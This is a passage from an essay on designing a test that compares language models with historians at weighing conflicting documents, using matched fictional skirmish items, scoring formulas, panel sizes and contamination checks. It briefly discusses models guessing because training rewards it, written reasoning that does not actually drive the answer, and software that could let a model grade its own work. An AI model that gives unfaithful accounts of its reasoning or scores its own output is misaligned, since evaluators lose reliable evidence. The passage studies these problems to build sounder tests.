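A correct answer also doesn't show that a model relied on the pages it cited. With web search turned off, the models answered 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions correctly, when guessing would have given 20%, so some of the correct answers in the main test probably owed little to the cited pages. An auditor who sees only an answer and its links can't tell which answers those were, or what other pages the product read but didn't use.

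## Building a test that compares models with historians

A search product's answer doesn't show how the product weighed the pages it used, so a comparison has to give models and historians the same fixed set of documents. No published study appears to have done this with conflicting documents and current models.

Gao and colleagues came closest to such a test because they included a comparison group of historians. The best models did about as well as the historians on questions that called for historical reasoning and on essays in the old examination style. Historians with reference works did far better at explaining terms and stating facts. But neither the models nor the historians had to work through contradictory documents, so the comparison is mainly about knowledge.

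*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models across academic fields, describes them as largely untested in history and archaeology. It found no systematic comparison of historical answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, but Gao and colleagues report one. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 18.8 to 24.0 but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 26.7 to 25.1.

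The University of New Mexico's classroom exercise *Historical Source Evaluation* reuses an 1892 *New York Times* article in which President Harrison proclaims a holiday for the anniversary of Columbus's voyage. Wineburg had earlier given the article to students. A high-achieving school student discussed what Columbus did and whether he deserved the honour, while history graduate students wondered about immigration and the political pressures on Harrison. ChatGPT's analysis resembled the graduate students' when the user was logged in. In an anonymous chat, it added two paragraphs on the morality of honouring Columbus and left out Catholics.

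This informal demonstration used one document and no conflicting source. Still, the difference between the two chats suggests that a model's answers can depend on what the product has stored about the user, so a proper test should start every request from a blank account.

### How history educators score sourcing

History teachers also need to know whether a student has thought about a source or merely given the right answer. In *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking*, Mark Smith and Joel Breakstone explain why the usual exams don't measure this. A multiple-choice answer shows only which option the student picked. A long essay based on documents tests argument, reading speed and writing at once, and students often quote the documents without considering who wrote them.

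Smith and Breakstone's alternative is a set of tasks called History Assessments of Thinking. Each task takes less than ten minutes and focuses on one skill. One shows a painting titled *The First Thanksgiving 1621*, with the artist's name and the date 1932. Students say whether they agree that the painting helps historians understand relations between the Wampanoag and the Pilgrims in 1621, and briefly explain why.

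The artist painted the scene 311 years after the event, so the date should make students doubt the painting. Many ignored the date. One thought the painting would help because "You can see how they are interacting with each other." Another rejected it, but only because it didn't match his or her belief that the two peoples had never had such a party. A model can reject a bad document for the same reason, so rejection alone isn't evidence of sourcing.

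The Digital Inquiry Group, which began at Stanford and publishes materials for history teachers, grades the answers on three levels:

| Level | Answer to the painting task |
|---|---|
| Proficient | Explains why the gap in time limits the painting as evidence of what happened in 1621 |
| Emergent | Questions the painting's reliability but doesn't fully explain the problem with the gap |
| Basic | Takes the painting at face value or gives an irrelevant reason |

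A student who says that artists' motives shape their pictures but doesn't mention the date gets the middle grade. That would be true of any painting, and a language model could easily say it without looking at the date.

In a task from the Stanford History Education Group (2017), students pick the fact that casts doubt on a document and explain their choice. One fact suggests that a print supposedly about the United States includes images from Denmark. Students need both the right fact and an adequate explanation to get the top grade. The question tells them that something is wrong with the document, so it doesn't test whether they would have looked for a problem unprompted.

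Smith and Breakstone also describe a contextualization task that uses two undated letters from the archives of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. In one, the First Lady reports the president's reluctance to act against lynching. In the other, Daisy Bates describes the abuse of black children at a previously all-white school. Students have to work out which letter came first. Many chose the one about the school because they assumed that integration had provoked the lynchings, although lynching had nearly disappeared by the 1950s. Several models failed a similar question on the *Matura*, in which they had to pick the oldest of three documents.

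### Checking that a task tests what it should

Here, a task is valid if people who answer it correctly use the intended reasoning. Smith and Breakstone checked this by having students think aloud. The students first practised thinking aloud during simple activities, such as loading lead into a mechanical pencil. During the tasks, a researcher asked "What are you thinking?" whenever a student was silent for more than three seconds. Questions after each task served only to clarify what the student had already said.

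It would have counted against a task if students who reasoned badly had answered it correctly, or if students who reasoned well had answered it incorrectly. In the painting task, every student who answered correctly had used the date. One student who answered incorrectly had recently scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in American history. He said the painting was useful because it "accurately shows" how the two groups behaved.

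A multiple-choice question from a national examination did much worse. It showed houses in a dust storm and asked which famous book described such conditions. The examiners meant it to test historical analysis, but none of the 27 students used any. One student correctly chose *The Grapes of Wrath* without having read any of the four books listed.

That comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice, because the dust storm question would be a poor test of analysis in any format. Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg (2018), in *History Assessments of Thinking*, made a better comparison by giving 26 high school students eight of the short tasks and multiple-choice versions of them. Both formats prompted historical thinking, but the written answers reflected the students' proficiency better, and the multiple-choice versions led to more reasoning unrelated to history.

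These studies validate the tasks for students, and mostly for strong ones. Smith and Breakstone interviewed students who had passed the Advanced Placement examination, so that poor reading wouldn't be mistaken for poor historical thinking. Nobody has shown that a language model's correct answers to these tasks come from the same reasoning as students' do.

### A skirmish in matched versions

The short tasks mostly involve one document, or two that don't conflict. A comparison with historians needs conflicting accounts and versions that differ in one respect at a time. Everything in the following example is fictional.

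On 3 May 1742, soldiers of the Duke of Aldmar fought militia from the town of Brennick. The reader gets four documents and has to say whether the fighting began at the mill or at the ferry.

| Document | Date | Where the fighting began |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from Captain Hale, one of the duke's officers | That evening | The mill |
| Diary of Sergeant Orren, of the town militia | That evening | The ferry |
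| *Aldmar Courier*, reprinting Hale's letter | A week later | The mill |
| School textbook that names no sources | 1958 | The mill |

Hale and Orren watched from about the same distance, and neither had seen the other's account. Three documents favour the mill, but there are only two known witnesses, one for each place. The textbook adds little because its author may have relied on the *Courier*. A careful reader would therefore leave the question open. Hale and Orren could also both be wrong. Denis Shemilt, in his commentary in *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking*, reports that when two sources disagree, many British students jump to the conclusion that one of them must be telling the truth.

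The disputed fact in this item is the place, the mill or the ferry, because neither man has an obvious reason to prefer either one. If the disputed fact were who fired first, both sides would have an interest in the answer, and exchanging the authors' names would turn two self-serving statements into two admissions. That would change the motives as well as the authors.

Each of the following pairs changes one thing:

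| What changes | One version | Matched version | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hale, who had a clear view, names the mill; Orren, whose view was poor, names the ferry | Hale names the ferry; Orren names the mill | Prefers Hale's answer in both |
| Dates | The mill account dates from that evening and the ferry account from 30 years later | The ferry account is the early one | Prefers the early account in both |
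| Lineage | The *Courier* reprints the mill letter | The *Courier*'s own reporter saw the fighting begin at the mill | Gives the mill more weight in the second |
| Order | The mill letter comes first | The mill letter comes last | Gives the same answer to both |

Small details can spoil such pairs. A newspaper can't reprint a letter a week after the battle if the author wrote it 30 years later, so the versions that swap dates have to leave the *Courier* out. In the versions on lineage, the *Courier*'s article should be worded the same whether it is a reprint or an original report, with only the line about its origin changed. That wording also has to differ from Hale's letter, or the article would look copied even in the version where it is original.

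A full test would need many such items, and they shouldn't all be about battles. In half of them, the officer should have the poor view, so that a preference for officers doesn't look like good judgement. Zhang and colleagues included questions such as who had custody of an object and which version of a document was current. They also recorded which answer the model chose rather than its position on the page, so a habit of choosing the first option couldn't be mistaken for a preference between sources.

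### Scoring the four abilities separately

Recognition is the share of cases in which the reader correctly says which witness was better placed to know. In some cases the witnesses should be equally good, so that "neither" is the right answer, because some models that could name the better of two records failed to notice ties. The question about the witnesses should be in a separate request from the question about the battle.

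Use measures how much the swap changes the reader's answer. It is how much more often the reader chooses the ferry when the better witness names the ferry than when that witness names the mill. To measure it, the test must require the reader to choose one of the two places.

Discounting copies needs another version of the item with no newspaper at all. The witnesses should be equally good, because a model that always follows the better one would leave no room for the newspaper to have an effect. Two differences then matter:

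effect of a copy = P(mill | reprint) − P(mill | no newspaper)

effect of a new witness = P(mill | own reporter) − P(mill | no newspaper)

Suppose a model chooses the mill 50% of the time without the newspaper, 62% with the reprint and 74% with the reporter's own account. The reprint raises the rate by 12 points and the reporter's account raises it by 24, so the model gives a copy half the weight of a new witness. For a careful reader, the reprint's effect would be close to 0 and the reporter's clearly larger. Both effects need to be reported, because a model that ignores newspapers altogether would also show no effect from the reprint.

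To measure abstention, the researchers add a third option, that the documents don't settle the question. They also need a version in which the documents do settle it, for example because two soldiers and two militiamen who stood at the ferry separately testified that the first shots came from there. The score is:

abstention = P(decline | unsettled) − P(decline | settled)

A model that declines in 70% of unsettled cases and 10% of settled ones scores 60 points. A model that always declines scores 0, as does one that never declines. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, an opinion piece for teachers, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) cite OpenAI research on why this matters. In training, a model gets the same score for answering "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so guessing cannot lower its score. A test that marks both as incorrect would give models the same reason to guess.

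### The two panels

A historian who read both versions of the skirmish would remember the first and notice the swap, so each historian should see only one version of each item, with the versions divided among the panel. A model can answer every version if each is sent in a separate request, because it keeps nothing from one request to the next.

If 20 historians each judge 20 items, half in each condition, the panel provides 200 answers per condition. This sounds like plenty, but historians differ in how strongly they respond to a witness's position, and 200 answers from 20 people say less about historians in general than 200 answers from 200 people would. The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of people. Suppose the historians' individual swap effects have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when each effect rests on only 20 answers. The 95% interval for the panel's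 average would then be:

| Historians | Margin on either side of the average |
|---|---|
| 8 | 33 points |
| 20 | 19 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

A panel the size of Wineburg's in the Lexington study could therefore distinguish historians from a model only if the difference were very large.

The historians' answers can't simply serve as a key, because experts often disagree. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three experts each judged whether 120 passages could plausibly have come from a writer in 1914. They agreed 79.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

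κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a kappa of 0.554, which implies a chance agreement of about 54% ((0.794 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.554). The experts found the task difficult and often had to do extra research. Agreement can be even lower on more interpretive questions. *Selective Reception* (2026) studies how later commentators read the mystical passages of Nachmanides, a medieval Jewish scholar. Two scholars of the tradition agreed only weakly on which relations between ideas a model had extracted correctly, partly because whether a commentator equates two ideas or merely associates them is open to interpretation.

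A fairer standard is to compare each historian with the average of all the others, then compare the model with those same averages. If the model is no further from them than a typical historian is, its answers are within the normal range for the profession. This test covers only the answers, and it would be easy to pass on items where the historians disagree widely.

The student panel shows whether the test measures anything that historians are better at. If students and historians have the same swap effect, common sense may be enough to notice who had the better view, and a model that matches the historians also matches the students. The students should be good readers, for the reason Smith and Breakstone give.

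All participants should receive the same page of background on the duke's war. Shemilt praises Ercikan and colleagues for a similar precaution, choosing a topic that none of their students knew and supplying all the information the tasks required.

However, because Aldmar is invented, nobody has the kind of background knowledge about it that helped one of Wineburg's historians interpret the Warren letter. The test can therefore measure sourcing and corroboration much better than contextualization. Testing contextualization would require real documents, which would reintroduce differences in background knowledge.

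### Reading a swap effect of 14 points

Suppose a model answers 200 items in each of two conditions, which swap which witness names the ferry and which names the mill. It chooses the ferry 62% of the time when the better witness names it, and 48% of the time when the better witness names the mill. The swap effect is 62 − 48 = 14 percentage points.

Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples, the standard error is:

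√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) = 0.049

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.7 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 4 to 24. The witness's position probably affects the model's answers, but the effect could be very small or as large as a quarter of the maximum.

The items are matched, so the researchers can also look at what happened to each one. The same percentages could come from these counts:

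| | Better witness names the mill: model chooses ferry | Better witness names the mill: model chooses mill |
|---|---|---|
| **Better witness names the ferry: model chooses ferry** | 84 | 40 |
| **Better witness names the ferry: model chooses mill** | 12 | 64 |

In 148 of the 200 items, the exchange made no difference to the answer. The model followed the better witness both times in 40 items and the worse witness both times in 12, and (40 − 12) / 200 gives the 14 points. Using these counts narrows the interval to about 7 to 21 points, because the calculation no longer includes the differences between items. The 12 items in which the model followed the worse witness may be random variation, which the researchers could check by asking each question several times.

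Suppose that the same model named the better witness in 196 of the 200 items, or 98%. Failures of recognition can't explain the small swap effect, because leaving out the four items in which it named the wrong witness would change the effect by only about two points, whichever way the model had answered them. The model could tell who had the better view, but this mostly didn't affect where it placed the fighting.

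Whether 14 points is poor by a historian's standards depends on the panel's average. If 20 historians averaged 60 points, with a margin of 19, the difference of 46 would be well outside the combined margin of about 21. If they averaged 30, the difference of 16 could be chance. An average of 30 might also mean that the items were weak, perhaps because the historians thought a man with a poor view could still have heard where the shots came from. Asking a few of them to think aloud would help show whether the items were at fault.

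### Whether written reasoning can replace a think-aloud

Researchers could grade a model's written reasoning much as Smith and Breakstone graded their recordings. For example, a model might write that Hale had the clearer view and that the *Courier* had only copied him.

Even with people, thinking aloud has limits. Wineburg explains that participants report the contents of their thoughts, not the processes that produce them. Shemilt questions whether speech is a more direct record of thought than writing, because people can rehearse a sentence before saying it. He suggests that researchers might learn more by asking students afterwards to explain and evaluate what they wrote.

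A model's reasoning sometimes doesn't support its answer. *Beg to Differ* (2025) studied this mismatch in several languages and identified four main types from 72 annotated cases. The human annotators agreed well on which answer to select (kappa of 0.70), but much less on whether the reasoning was logically coherent (0.39). Grading a model's reasoning would therefore add a good deal of error to the test.

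A careful reader can spot a mismatch between reasoning and answer, but reasoning that fits the answer without having influenced it is harder to detect. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, describes informal experiments in which models explained how they distinguished genuine old passages from imitations. The models were very good at spotting imitations written by other models, and their explanations were plausible, but the paper calls such explanations "slightly theatrical and Holmesian". A model that had recognised the imitations by some other feature of the text could have given the same explanations.

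Thorough reasoning isn't a sign of a correct answer either, judging by *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases. Three people rated how comprehensive the models' legal reasoning was in 60 instances, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision. But the raters hardly agreed with one another (0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), and such noisy ratings could hide a real connection.

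None of these results shows whether the written reasoning caused the answer, but the matched versions offer a partial check. If a model mentions the witnesses' views in 90% of its responses but has a swap effect of 14 points, most of those mentions made no difference to the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat like this when it called an analyst's statistics suspicious and still gave the analyst considerable weight.

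Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. They could change "Hale had the clearer view" to "Orren had the clearer view" and have the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, that sentence probably didn't determine it. This works only when researchers have access to the full reasoning. The model may also correct the altered sentence instead of following it, because the sentence contradicts the documents.

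A model's written reasoning can suggest why its answers changed or didn't, and so help decide which versions to write next, but it can't replace those versions. Historians' remarks have the same limit, and should count as evidence of their reasoning only if the exchange also affects their answers.

### Contamination

The standard tests of historical thinking may already be in a model's training data. The Digital Inquiry Group publishes its Battle of Lexington lesson online, including the documents and the teachers' materials, which it updated in June 2026. A model trained on discussions of Wineburg's study could rank the textbook last because those discussions report that the historians did.

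Researchers can look for signs of such memory in exams that are already public. *Matura* scores were steady from year to year, and Trzoss and colleagues point out that models did worst on questions that needed specific knowledge of communist Poland, even though the answers were just as available to memorise. These patterns can't rule out memorisation for any single question.

Using invented battles prevents a model from recalling the answer, but it can still recall the method. The grading guide for the Thanksgiving painting is public too, and a model could learn from it to write that a gap in time limits a source. The University of New Mexico expects models to leave out less context as their training data includes more material on historical thinking. Swapping the dates of the accounts tests whether a model has learned to give later accounts less weight. If it has only learned the phrases,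 its answers won't change.

Once researchers publish their items, later models may train on those too, so researchers should keep some items private and compare scores on the public and private sets. Johansen and colleagues note that much historical material has never been digitised, so items built from real documents could draw on archives. A model can't have read a letter that exists only on paper, although it may know a great deal about the event the letter describes.

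### Prompts that give away the skill

Wineburg's historians checked who had written a document without being told to. If a prompt asks a model to assess each source's reliability, the test can't show whether the model would have done so unprompted. Less obvious hints also affect scores. When Gao and colleagues told models to act as historians, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 26.7 to 32.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 13.0 to 19.4.

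Wineburg and Ziv recommend hints of this kind to teachers, because chatbots asked to weigh the evidence for and against a claim often mention that experts disagree. This is good advice for users, but a score obtained with such a prompt doesn't describe what people get when they just ask their question.

The test should therefore use two prompts. One only asks where the fighting began, and the other also tells the reader to consider who wrote each document and whether the accounts are independent. The difference between a model's scores on the two prompts measures how much it depends on the added instruction. Both panels should answer the same two prompts, with different people assigned to each prompt.

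The test should also avoid giving the historians hints. If they were invited to a study of "how experts evaluate sources," they would know what to look for. They can't forget a question once they have read it, so they should answer all the questions about where the fighting began before they see any about which witness had the better view. Some items should contain no conflict, or they will soon expect one every time.

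### Graders who reward fluency

Under Polish examiners' marking rules, essays on the wrong side of a question received almost the same marks as essays on the right side. Readers without marking rules can be just as easy to impress. In a pilot study by Wineburg and Ziv's group, students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One praised it because "It touches on everything you could think of to ask."

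Having a language model grade the answers doesn't solve the problem. In the legal study, three model judges agreed with each other much more than the human raters did (0.41 compared with 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.16 to 0.33. The judges may have favored the same kinds of answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

*Selective Reception* used a model judge to compare systems and checked the judge against the relations both scholars agreed on. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced all the reported scores but hardly matched the scholars, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched them moderately well. The researchers also found that their software could silently let a model grade its own work, and they fixed this before any of the reported runs.

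The four main scores in the skirmish test don't require graders, because the reader only has to choose an answer. One objection to multiple choice is that people can pick the right option for irrelevant reasons. That objection is weaker here because each score comes from the difference between versions, so a reader who guesses, or who matches a word in the question to a word in a document, gains nothing when the authors change places.

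Short explanations are still worth collecting because they may reveal a good reason for an unexpected answer. Historians should grade them on a scale like the one for the Thanksgiving painting, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and people and models should have the same word limit. The researchers can also secretly include a polished explanation that ignores who wrote the documents and a clumsy one that correctly says Orren couldn't see the mill, to check whether any grader gives the polished one a higher mark for its prose.
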